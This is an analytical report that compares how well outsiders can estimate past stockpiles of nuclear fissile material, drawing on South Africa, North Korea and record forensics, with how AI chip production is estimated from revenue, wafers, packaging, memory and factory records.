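For HEU, the panel estimated the capacity of the Pierrelatte plant from its uranium supply, its electricity use and its similarity in size to Capenhurst. It settled on 300,000 SWU a year, which over nearly 30 years could have produced about 35 tonnes of HEU after allowing for other fuel. None of these methods shows how many years the plant spent making weapon-grade uranium. Philippe and Glaser later concluded that the plant had a smaller capacity and a shorter productive period.

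### The current estimates

This table compares the panel's 2010 estimates with the newest ones, which describe the start of 2025. It covers stocks in or available for weapons, except for India's HEU, which is for submarines.

| State and material | 2010 (tonnes) | 2025 (tonnes) | Largest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, HEU | 770 ± 120 | 672 ± 120 | Total enrichment work |
| Russia, plutonium | 88 ± 8 | 88 ± 8 | Reactor power |
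| China, HEU | 16 ± 4 | 14 ± 3 | Capacity of Heping |
| China, plutonium | 1.8 ± 0.5 | 2.9 ± 0.6 | Reactor power |
| France, HEU | 26 ± 6 | 25 ± 6 | Capacity and productive years of Pierrelatte |
| France, plutonium | 6 ± 1 | 6 ± 1 | Military use of power stations |
| Israel, HEU | not estimated | 0.3 | Whether Israel obtained it from the United States |
| Israel, plutonium | 0.8 ± 0.15 | 0.87 ± 0.1 | Reactor power and tritium production |
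| India, HEU | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 6.1 ± 2.4 | Enrichment capacity and level |
| India, plutonium | 0.5 ± 0.15 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | How steadily the reactors ran |
| Pakistan, HEU | 2.6 ± 1 | 5.5 ± 1.6 | Centrifuge capacity |
| Pakistan, plutonium | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.62 ± 0.21 | Reactor operation and reprocessing |
| North Korea, HEU | not estimated | 0.33 to 1.86 | Undeclared plants |
| North Korea, plutonium | 0.034 | 0.04 | Reactor operation and use in tests |

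(The 2010 figures for Israel's and Pakistan's plutonium are for total production.)

### Have revisions stayed within the stated ranges?

*Fissile Material Stockpiles and Production, 2008* (Glaser and Mian, 2008) estimated the world stock of highly enriched uranium at 1,670 tonnes, plus or minus 300. Two years later, the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated it at 1,475 tonnes, plus or minus 125. Russia and the United States were diluting about 40 tonnes a year into reactor fuel, which accounts for about 80 tonnes of the decrease. The other 115 tonnes or so came from re-estimation, well within the earlier margin of error. The margin narrowed mainly because of new evidence on Russia.

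Totals can also differ because of what they include. SIPRI's *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2010* gives about 1,270 tonnes of HEU, excluding 208 tonnes awaiting dilution. Adding them brings the figure to 1,478 tonnes, almost exactly the panel's total. Most of the fall since then, to 1,240 tonnes, is due to dilution.

The newer estimates of China's HEU and Israel's plutonium are within the 2010 ranges, but the current estimate of China's plutonium is 2.9 tonnes, above the 2010 range's upper limit of 2.3 tonnes. The estimate moved outside the range even though China had stopped producing plutonium about 20 years before the earlier estimate.

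The estimate for French HEU may have been even further off. In 2010 the panel's range was 20 to 32 tonnes. Philippe and Glaser's 2014 analysis supports an estimate of between 6 and 10 tonnes, with a margin of 2 tonnes. The SIPRI appendix mentions this in a footnote but keeps 25 tonnes in its table.

An estimate of a country's total stock can also stay about the same when the estimates for individual reactors change a lot. Albright and colleagues had estimated that the three French reactors covered by the union's data made 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, plus or minus 0.2. The panel's figure was about 4 tonnes, a difference of more than five times that margin. Yet its estimate for the whole French stock stayed close to earlier ones, because it also revised the estimated contributions of other reactors.

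The margins mostly cover errors that analysts can quantify, such as a 5 percent error in a reactor's power. They do not cover mistaken premises about what a plant was doing, like those behind the early estimates for Capenhurst. Russia's plutonium figure has not changed since 2010, but that is little evidence of its accuracy, since an estimate can also stay the same for lack of new evidence.

The panel suggested in 2010 that Russia and France could begin by publishing just their total plutonium and total HEU, as Britain had done in 1998. Neither has done so. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would stop disclosing even the size of its warhead stockpile.

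## Can a first declaration be shown to be complete?

If Russia or France published its totals, inspectors could weigh and sample the listed material. To judge whether the list left anything out, they would have to estimate how much the country had ever made and used, and a hidden stock smaller than the error in that estimate could go undetected.

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as non-weapon states must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, which checks the declaration for correctness and completeness. But they have no legal duty to describe their past production in detail, as Göttsche points out in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. The IAEA checked declarations from South Africa and North Korea in the early 1990s. It eventually accepted South Africa's. It found North Korea's false but could not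 establish how much plutonium was missing from it.

### Why a large programme leaves more room

The same percentage error can leave far more material unaccounted for in a large programme than in a small one. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that American and Russian warheads of the 1980s contained on average about 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of HEU. North Korea's reactor had produced an estimated 77 kilograms of plutonium by 2020. One percent of that is about 0.8 kilograms, or a fifth of the plutonium in one of those warheads.

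American production reactors made 103.4 tonnes of plutonium, and 1 percent of that is 1.03 tonnes, enough for about 260 warheads. One percent of the country's 850 tonnes of HEU is 8.5 tonnes, enough for 340. (The two figures should not be added, because most modern warheads contain both materials.)

These margins matter more as arsenals shrink. Göttsche imagines a country that has cut its arsenal to 300 warheads but has enough other material for 1,000 more, plus or minus 300, so the uncertainty is as large as the arsenal. For North Korea, he takes a rough stock of 35 kilograms of plutonium and 750 kilograms of HEU, with errors of 10 and 20 percent, and gets an uncertainty of only about seven warheads.

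A small programme is easier to check only if the percentage error is also small. In South Africa it was initially about 70 percent.

### South Africa: 370 tonnes of badly measured tails

South Africa made HEU at a pilot enrichment plant from 1978 to 1989 and built six bombs with it. It then dismantled them, joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory in October. The government did not mention the bombs, and the treaty did not require it to. Secrecy had been part of its strategy. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an official said the government would have revealed the weapons only with "its back to the wall". Inspectors soon suspected a weapons programme anyway, because the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation held a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal.

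The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the corporation first offered the pilot plant's operating records, but the inspectors wanted more. They obtained electricity data from 1980 onwards, records of uranium imports, the corporation's own figures for unaccounted-for material, and the accounts of both the pilot plant and a larger plant that made reactor fuel. Safeguards agreements require countries to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. The corporation withheld only the shipping papers for some imports, to protect its suppliers.

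The inspectors could not balance the pilot plant's uranium-235, and the main difficulty was the tails. Operators had measured the HEU carefully but had neither weighed nor sampled the tails accurately, because they were worth little money. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, explains how much this mattered. The tails filled some 600 cylinders, usually in five or six layers, and their uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent over the years. The corporation put the average at 0.456 percent, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. There were about 370,600 kilograms of tails, so the error in their uranium-235 content was

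370,600 × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

Two standard errors, the usual margin for 95 percent confidence, come to 526 kilograms. Uranium-235 that entered the plant and is not in the tails must have gone into the product or been lost, so the estimate of HEU production had the same margin. Cochran calculated that the HEU should contain about 758 kilograms of uranium-235, plus or minus 526. (His abstract gives the margin as 256 kilograms, which does not match the corporation's figure or the calculation above.) He assumed that each South African bomb needed up to 60 kilograms of HEU, containing 54 kilograms of uranium-235. The margin was enough for nearly ten bombs, more than the country had built.

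The gap between the expected and declared amounts was much smaller. South African officials said only that 526 kilograms was over five times the gap. Cochran inferred that the gap was less than 105 kilograms (a fifth of 526) and probably more than 88 (a sixth), since the officials would otherwise have said "six times". That is still enough uranium for about two bombs. The officials believed the missing uranium was in the tails. Cochran replied that better measurements could just as easily widen the gap as close it.

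In September 1992 the IAEA reported "no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built nuclear weapons. The inspectors had already been to two of the programme's sites without recognising what they were. At Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, they had seen a corrugated metal building that the air force said it used for storage. The site also had two shafts dug for nuclear tests that never took place. Near Pretoria they had visited an abandoned laboratory, Building 5000, where Cochran thinks engineers probably did the early weapons work.

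None of this made the declared quantity of HEU wrong, because the government had melted down the bomb cores and returned the metal to the corporation before the safeguards agreement took effect. But it shows that a lack of evidence can mean very little. De Klerk had also ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents on 17 March 1993, and they finished on 23 March, the day before his announcement.

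The inspectors made four more visits to examine the discrepancy. By September 1993 they had reduced it substantially, mainly by reviewing the records of particular operating and shutdown periods with the plant's staff. They also used thousands of operating records to calculate how much HEU the pilot plant could have made, allowing for chemical losses peculiar to its process. This second check tests completeness more directly, because the plant's capacity limits how much undeclared HEU it could have made. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amounts the plant could have made were consistent with the declaration.

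Enough records of the bombs' HEU parts survived for the inspectors to match them with the corporation's accounts. But nobody kept records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme, because officials regarded it as ordinary metal.

The larger plant's uranium-235 did not balance either. Inspectors had left that plant until later because it was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. According to Heinonen's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), work on the low-enriched uranium continued after the 1993 finding. Göttsche writes that it took several more years to measure the various wastes fully, and that only then did inspectors state that all the HEU was accounted for. South Africa had one HEU plant, had kept its tails and let inspectors go wherever they asked, so a larger or less willing country would be much harder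 to check.

### North Korea: two percentages that did not match

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods removed from its Yongbyon reactor. The rods had contained 84 grams of plutonium. It said the rest of the reactor's first load of fuel was still inside.

North Korea showed the separated plutonium to IAEA inspectors, who found that 2.4 percent of it was plutonium-240. They also sampled the liquid waste from reprocessing, which always contains a little unextracted plutonium. If all the waste had come from the declared rods, its plutonium would have had the same composition. But only about 2.25 percent of it was plutonium-240, so some of it must have come from other fuel that had spent less time in a reactor.

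The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium. The extra fuel could have come from the Yongbyon reactor, a smaller Soviet-supplied research reactor nearby, or both.

The two percentages prove that there was a second source, but not how large it was. If the undeclared plutonium contained 2.0 percent plutonium-240, it would make up three-eighths of the plutonium in the waste:

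(5/8 × 2.4) + (3/8 × 2.0) = 2.25

If it contained 2.2 percent, it would make up three-quarters:

(1/4 × 2.4) + (3/4 × 2.2) = 2.25

Inspectors would need measurements of other isotopes to choose between such mixtures, and in the early 1990s they measured only a few. They never fully reconstructed the country's production.

North Korea made a second declaration in 2008, during talks with the United States and four other countries, and reportedly handed over 18,000 pages of records to support it. The United States proposed a plan for checking the declaration, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials has reprinted. Experts would have had access to original documents and to any site they asked to see, including undeclared ones. They would have interviewed staff and sampled the waste and the reactor's graphite, which records the reactor's lifetime output. Little is publicly known about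 what anyone learned from the records. North Korea stopped giving foreigners this kind of access in April 2009.

### Can operating records be trusted?

In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) studied how much inspectors could learn from a reactor's records, using the archive of JEEP II, a Norwegian research reactor that ran at 2 megawatts from 1966 to 2018. Its operators recorded every start and shutdown in logbooks. Instruments recorded temperatures and radiation levels, at first on rolls of paper and later on memory cards.

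The team compared records from two instruments for a week in early 2010. A paper chart showed how much the reactor heated its cooling water, and a digital file showed the electric current in radiation detectors around the core. Both readings rise and fall with the reactor's power, and both records showed the same six shutdowns on 6 February. Over the week the reactor produced 9.36 megawatt-days of heat, about 67 percent of what it could have produced by running continuously. For a plutonium reactor, inspectors could add up such totals between refuellings to calculate how much plutonium had formed in the fuel.

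A forger would have to make the charts, digital files and handwritten logs agree. Forensic examiners could also look for signs that someone wrote the logs after the dates on them. The age of paper is hard to determine, but some inks contain ingredients that manufacturers used only in certain years. Writing also leaves faint dents in the pages underneath, which examiners can detect up to seven sheets down and in documents up to 60 years old. The dents can show whether someone wrote the pages of a logbook in the right order.

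For digital records, Reistad and colleagues published a cryptographic hash of one file. The hash is a string of characters that would change if the file changed, so anyone can now check that the file is the same as it was in July 2021, when the team opened it. The hash cannot show whether someone had changed the file before then.

The Norwegian test was easy because the records were honest, the reactor's design had never changed, and an experienced staff member explained the entries to the team. Reistad and colleagues wonder why a government with something to hide would forge thousands of pages when it could claim to have lost them. They expect inspectors would go back to physical samples if serious doubts remained.

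### What reprocessing waste can reveal

Reprocessing waste is a promising source of samples because it can outlast the reactor and the separation plant. It contains dozens of isotopes in amounts that depend on how the fuel was used. Some help show when the reactor ran, and others indicate the fuel's burnup, which is low when a reactor is making weapon-grade plutonium.

*Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* describes an attempt to infer a reactor's history from the isotopes in its waste. The researchers used fast statistical models in place of full reactor simulations, as Rademacher and Göttsche did for graphite. They tested the method on 600 invented samples, each from a single batch of fuel. It identified which of three reactor types a sample came from in all but two cases. In 573 cases, it also gave ranges that contained the true burnup, age, enrichment and power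 density.

That success rate was largely to be expected, because the researchers chose ranges that should each contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The more useful result is that most of the ranges were much narrower than the ones the researchers started with. The test could not reveal errors in the models, because the researchers used the same models to generate the invented samples and to analyze them.

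A waste tank usually holds a mixture, as in North Korea, so the researchers tested the method on 190 invented mixtures of two batches. It usually worked when one batch had a high burnup and the other a low one. It mostly failed when both had low burnup, which is the case that matters most for weapons. In those cases it could show that the burnup was below 15 megawatt-days per kilogram, but fuel for weapon-grade plutonium has a burnup of only about one.

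Göttsche reports a more encouraging simulation that also used the government's declaration. In his scenario, a country declares that it ran a reactor once, ten years ago, with a burnup of 1.8 megawatt-days per kilogram. It conceals an earlier run, 30 years ago, that had a burnup of 0.8 and produced purer plutonium. The waste from both runs is in one tank, and inspectors measure five isotopes in it, each to within 5 percent.

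The calculation recovered the age and burnup of both runs, and the proportions of the mixture, even without the declaration. When Göttsche entered the declared run's age as 9 to 11 years and its burnup as 1.7 to 1.9, the uncertainty about the hidden run fell by 30 to 50 percent. An incomplete declaration can therefore help reveal what it leaves out, if the part it includes is true.

This was a single case, and several assumptions made it easier than the mixtures on which the other method failed. The measurement error was half as large, and the program searched only burnups up to 3, compared with 50 in the other study. The program also assumed that the waste came from exactly two runs. A real inspector would not know the number of runs, and a country with a long production history might have mixed waste from dozens.

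Inspectors can also compare evidence from different kinds of plant. In an example from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a country has 320 kilograms of HEU containing uranium-236, a sign that the uranium had already been in a reactor. This implies that the reactor also made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, and that almost 100 tonnes of tails containing uranium-236 are left over. If the country declares no plutonium, inspectors can ask where it went. The country might have bought the used uranium abroad, but it would need records of the purchase.

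The main advantage of combining sources is that a government trying to hide one batch of material would have to falsify the evidence at every plant the batch had passed through.

### Keeping the evidence until someone can use it

Göttsche expected in the early 2020s that it would take at least another decade to develop and test these methods fully. Until then, governments can help most by preserving the evidence. The International Panel on Fissile Materials recommends that they leave the cores of closed production reactors intact until international teams have sampled them. This need not cost much, because the cores become less radioactive with time, which already gives owners a reason to wait. Several American and former Soviet reactors are sealed in concrete while their radioactivity decays.

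Waste tanks need similar care, since inspectors may be unable to reach waste that a government has permanently buried. Sampling the waste before burial would preserve most of the information. Governments can also practise on plants that are not secret. The United States did so with Canada in 2021 and with Britain in 2022, when teams cut graphite samples from a closed British reactor.

Records can disappear through ordinary tidying up. JEEP II's instruments filled about 700 metres of chart paper in a typical year, but only about 75 rolls remain, all from 2008 to 2013. They sit on shelves labelled "discard after 5 years". The handwritten logbooks survived. Scanning old records and publishing their hashes would make later tampering easier to detect. Interviewing operators before they retire or die would also help, because outsiders can easily misread the logs.

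### People who know

A hidden stock might leave no trace that inspectors could find, but someone must have made and hidden it. In March 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a future system of nuclear controls should encourage scientists and engineers to report violations. He knew that after the First World War, Germans who told the Allies about breaches of the disarmament rules had received heavy sentences for espionage, because the peace treaty had left Germany's secrecy laws in force.

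Joseph Rotblat, who left the American bomb project in 1944, later argued that a treaty banning nuclear weapons should require every country to make such reporting a legal right and duty. The International Panel on Fissile Materials supports the idea but acknowledges that scientists have rarely done this. Ken Alibek joined the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1975 and kept working there after officials told him that the work broke a treaty but that the Americans had a secret programme too. Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in prison for disclosures that still inform estimates of Israel's plutonium. Israel, however, had not signed the treaty that would have made its weapons illegal.

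Outsiders and exiles face less danger, but their motives may be harder to judge. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, possibly using information from a foreign government. A false accusation could do serious political damage, so the IAEA would need the staff and authority to investigate reports before acting on them. When the panel wrote in 2009, the agency had no formal channel for reports from individuals or private groups. The panel suggested copying the International Criminal Court, which accepts information from anyone, decides whether there are grounds to investigate, and has a unit to protect witnesses.

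An insider's report could be useful without being proof. Inspectors who take environmental samples across a whole country could easily miss a small centrifuge plant, but they would be much more likely to find it if someone had told them roughly where to look.

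## How well can outsiders already estimate past AI chip production?

Outside estimates of AI chip production come mostly from published company accounts. For NVIDIA, the largest designer, the main public estimates are within about 15 percent of figures the company has disclosed. One estimate for Amazon was almost 80 percent too high, and estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Few companies have published unit counts, so analysts have had few chances to test their methods.

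### The current totals

In October 2026, Juniewicz and You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Their employer, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts the growth in 2023 at about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between products, as NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of its next generation of chips by July 2026.

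These figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database and measure computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of NVIDIA's H100, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The choice of unit can change how large a stockpile appears, as it did when analysts measured HEU by weight or by uranium-235 content. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with American export rules. Those chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished AI models.

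Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data puts chip sales at more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and about 20 million since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total computing capacity recently grew 2.6 times in a year. At that pace, the total would have reached roughly 32 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026.

Most of the database's 90 percent ranges are wide, running from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The total of 20 million H100-equivalents also leaves out smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. That could still be as much as 2 million H100-equivalents. The total doesn't subtract retired chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the Chinese share leaves out smuggled ones, so these figures don't show how many working chips are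 in any one place.

### Dividing revenue by price

The main method is a simple division:

chips sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average price

NVIDIA reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to divide the revenue among chip generations, then estimates prices from press and analyst reports.

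The closest nuclear counterpart to estimating chip production from revenue is calculating plutonium production from reactor heat, which also combines an official total with an estimated conversion factor. But physics limits the plutonium factor to a fairly narrow range, while the price of a chip depends on bargaining, shortages and what the seller includes. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue outside China to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. That would be about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

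Google has mostly used its own AI chips, called TPUs, instead of selling them. Analysts therefore estimate what it pays Broadcom, the company that manages their production, which was about $12 billion in 2025. To get a price, they add up the cost of the dies, memory and packaging and allow for Broadcom's profit margin:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI considers margins of 50 to 65 percent plausible. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and about $14,300 at the higher one. At those prices, $12 billion would buy 1.2 million chips or 840,000.

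Analysts also have to estimate which models Google bought. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about models and margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36 percent, according to its *Changelog*. The mix of models has kept changing. Somala and You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that in one quarter of 2026 the number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65 percent to 800,000, while their computing power doubled.

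Revenue also excludes chips that a company has made but not sold. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, new export rules had stopped NVIDIA from selling H20s it had already made for China, and it wrote off $1.9 billion of them. Company accounts value unsold chips at what they cost to make, which was about $3,000 each for the H20s. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a second database, on chip components, converts the write-off into 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches press estimates. Dividing by the selling price of about $12,000 would have given fewer than 160,000.

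### Wafers, packaging and memory

Analysts can also start from what the factories produce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, publishes its revenue from each generation of manufacturing technology. Its most advanced wafers brought in $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At an estimated $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated 385,000.

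Estimating AI chip production from wafer capacity resembles estimating HEU production from uranium purchases, which for the United States gave an upper limit less than twice the declared amount. Wafer capacity gives a much looser limit. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones and other products.

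Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory set much tighter limits on estimates of AI chip production. The same four designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's capacity for the main type of advanced packaging, and about 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value. Packaging yield is also less uncertain. In the established version of the process, 95 to 99 percent of packages work, while typically 50 to 85 percent of advanced processor dies do.

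TSMC's packaging capacity roughly doubled during 2025, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month. TSMC does not publish these figures, so Epoch AI takes year-end estimates from industry analysts and assumes steady growth between them. The nuclear counterpart is an enrichment plant's capacity, which is easy to misjudge while the plant is growing, as at Capenhurst.

The group calculates its component estimates from its own sales estimates, so they serve as a consistency check, not an independent count of chips. It estimates that NVIDIA's chips required 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to the bank JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. For Google, the group estimates 51,000 and the bank 70,000, perhaps because the bank included other chips that Broadcom handles. None of these numbers comes from the manufacturers, and analysts who use the same industry reports can make the same mistakes.

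The chip industry's nearest equivalent to an inventory difference is the high-bandwidth memory left over after subtracting the four designers' use. In the last quarter of 2024, 36 percent of the world's supply, worth about $2.65 billion, was unexplained. The next quarter, the share was 15 percent. American restrictions on selling this memory to China had taken effect in December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. At likely prices, those stacks were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, roughly half to two-thirds of the unexplained amount. The rest could be purchases by other designers, stocks held by suppliers or errors in the estimates.

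### Power

Electricity consumption is less useful for counting chips than it was for estimating HEU. Diffusion plants used electricity to enrich uranium, so their past consumption indicated how much they had produced. A data centre's consumption comes from running chips that have already been made, and it shows nothing about chips in storage or at other sites.

Analysts also need to know which chips are installed. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 needs 1,500 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and an older A100 needs 1,000. A data centre with 100 megawatts for computing could therefore hold about 67,000 H100s or 100,000 A100s. The power totals in the sales database can't be used to check its chip counts, because Epoch AI calculates them from those counts.

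### How the estimates compare with disclosed figures

Three companies have disclosed enough for a comparison.

| Chips | Outside estimate | Disclosed figure | Error | Was it a fair test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, through October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% | No: analysts adjusted prices to fit |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, through October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% | Partly: the disclosure came first |
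| Amazon Trainium2, through 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% | Yes |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 2024 | 25,000 to 26,000 | about 25,000, inferred | 0 to +4% | Unclear: the official figure covers other products |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 2025 | 81,000 to 108,000 | about 110,000, inferred | −2% to −27% | Partly: calculated afterwards from an earlier price report |

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the company's figures in late 2025, excluding sales to China. The Hopper estimate is close to his figure partly because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions to fit it. In January 2026, the group fixed a coding error that had made its prices too high. The lower prices pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so the group raised its price assumptions again, which brought the count back almost to where it had been.

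The Blackwell estimate was below the disclosed figure. Huang's slide showed 6 million, but he counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell chip separately, so the figure corresponds to about 3 million chips. Anyone who didn't realize this would have counted twice as many chips as there were. If he rounded to the nearest million dies, the true number was between 2.75 and 3.25 million chips, which makes the estimate 8 to 22 percent too low. The errors in the 1985 estimates of American fissile material were similar. A 15 percent shortfall is about 460,000 chips, some 18 times as many as OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4.

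Amazon provides the best test because the outside estimate was published before the company's own figure. In early January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs for its own data centres. On 5 February, Amazon announced that it had more than 1.4 million.

The group had started from satellite images of two large Amazon data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, and from Amazon's statements about them. It estimated that they held about a million of the chips, then added a rough guess for Amazon's other sites. The two sites would have held about 41 percent of all Trainium2 chips if the total was 2.5 million, but about 74 percent if the total was the one implied by Amazon's announcement. The images gave a sound minimum, and most of the error probably came from estimating the number of chips elsewhere.

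A forecast based on packaging did better. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates about the same number for 2025, although Amazon has not published a yearly breakdown.

Cambricon, a publicly listed Chinese chip designer, reported making 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025, about 410 percent more than in 2024. That implies a 2024 total of about 25,000, which matches outside estimates for its main AI chip alone, the Siyuan 590. But Cambricon also sold about 14,000 cheaper chips in 2024, so the figures agree only if nearly all of those were made before 2024.

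Cambricon's accounts can also be used to test the revenue method. Press reports in September 2025 put the price of a Siyuan 590 at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Dividing the year's revenue of 6.48 billion yuan by those prices gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips, while the company's unit figures imply about 110,000. For 2024, the same prices give an estimate that is 22 to 42 percent too low. One customer accounted for 79 percent of 2024 revenue and probably received a large discount.

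### Huawei

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. It is not listed on a stock market and hasn't published a unit count that could settle how many it makes. Epoch AI collected the 2025 estimates below. The last column converts them to H100-equivalents using Epoch's rates of about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for the newer 910C.

| Source | 910B | 910C | All Ascend chips | H100-equivalents |
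|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 550,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given | about 230,000 from the 910C alone |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | about 530,000 |

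SemiAnalysis and Bernstein differ by only 15 percent in the number of chips, but by about 40 percent in computing power, because they disagree about how many were 910Cs. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed. Epoch's 90 percent range is 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, which excludes both Bernstein's figure and the American government's. The range therefore depends heavily on SemiAnalysis being right about the share of 910Cs.

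The largest gap, between 200,000 and 805,000 chips, may exist because the sources counted different things. Huawei imported processor dies from TSMC until the United States tightened its export rules. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If so, both figures could be right, and about three-quarters of Huawei's 2025 output contained foreign parts. The larger figure would then be the relevant one for estimating how many chips China has, while the smaller would better indicate how many it could make once its foreign parts ran out.

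Yield adds to the uncertainty about domestic production. If a Chinese fab's yield could be anywhere from 50 to 85 percent, the same number of wafers would give 1.7 times as many working dies at the top of the range as at the bottom.

Memory supply probably does not explain the gap in the 2025 estimates. A 910B uses four memory stacks. If a 910C uses eight, the 800,000 chips in the best estimate would need 5.6 million stacks, fewer than the 7 million that Samsung reportedly shipped to Chinese companies in December 2024. The higher estimates are therefore possible, though Huawei would have needed most of that shipment or other supplies. Memory could become a tighter limit as these stocks run down.

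Evidence from data centres is also thin. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. That figure is based partly on customs records, which can help with counting imported chips, but the count of domestic chips depends on production estimates like those for Huawei.

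Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double production of the 910C in 2026, to about 600,000. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in September that supply could not keep up with demand. Orders for Ascend chips are therefore a poor guide to how many Huawei has made.

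## Which factory records could show how many AI chips were made?

Outsiders have to estimate how many AI chips Huawei or NVIDIA has made, but the factories track production wafer by wafer. Inspectors could use these records to count past production far more precisely, and could check the count by comparing records from separate companies. The main doubts are whether the older records still exist and whether they identify AI chips correctly.

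### What the factories write down

A fab moves wafers in batches of 25, called lots. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a fab engineer's account, describes the manufacturing execution system, which is the software that controls this movement. The software gives each lot a number and a product code, sends the lot from machine to machine, and records which machine handled it at each step and when. Wafers sometimes break, and engineers sometimes split a lot for an experiment, so an inspector would have to follow individual wafers instead of multiplying the number of lots by 25.

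The machines also produce logs. In the engineer's example, a fab has 1,000 machines that each report 250 signals, such as temperature and pressure. At one reading a second, they produce about 1,000 terabytes of data a year. The logs of the lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, are probably the most useful for counting. These machines expose a wafer one small rectangle at a time, so the number of exposures shows roughly how many wafers went through. But test wafers and repeated exposures raise the number of exposures without adding any chips.

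Each die gets a unique identifier before the wafer is cut, according to *Integrating Data From Design, Manufacturing, And The Field* in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* explains that this electronic chip ID typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. The fab writes the ID during testing by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon. An inspector can later read it through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package.

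| Record | Who holds it | What it counts | Does it separate AI chips from other products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot histories | Fab | Wafers started, finished and scrapped | By product code, which someone has to match to a chip |
| Machine logs and exposure counts | Fab | Wafers passing through each machine | Only when matched to lot histories |
| Wafer test results | Fab or testing company | Working and faulty dies | By product code |
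| Electronic chip IDs | The chips themselves, and probably the fab | Individual dies | Only with a list that links IDs to products |
| Packaging records | Packaging plant | Packages started and finished | Usually, because most AI chips have high-bandwidth memory beside the processor |
| Memory deliveries | Memory maker and packaging plant | Memory stacks | Largely, because AI chips use most of this memory |
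| Invoices | Seller and buyer | Chips sold | By product name, if the order is honest |
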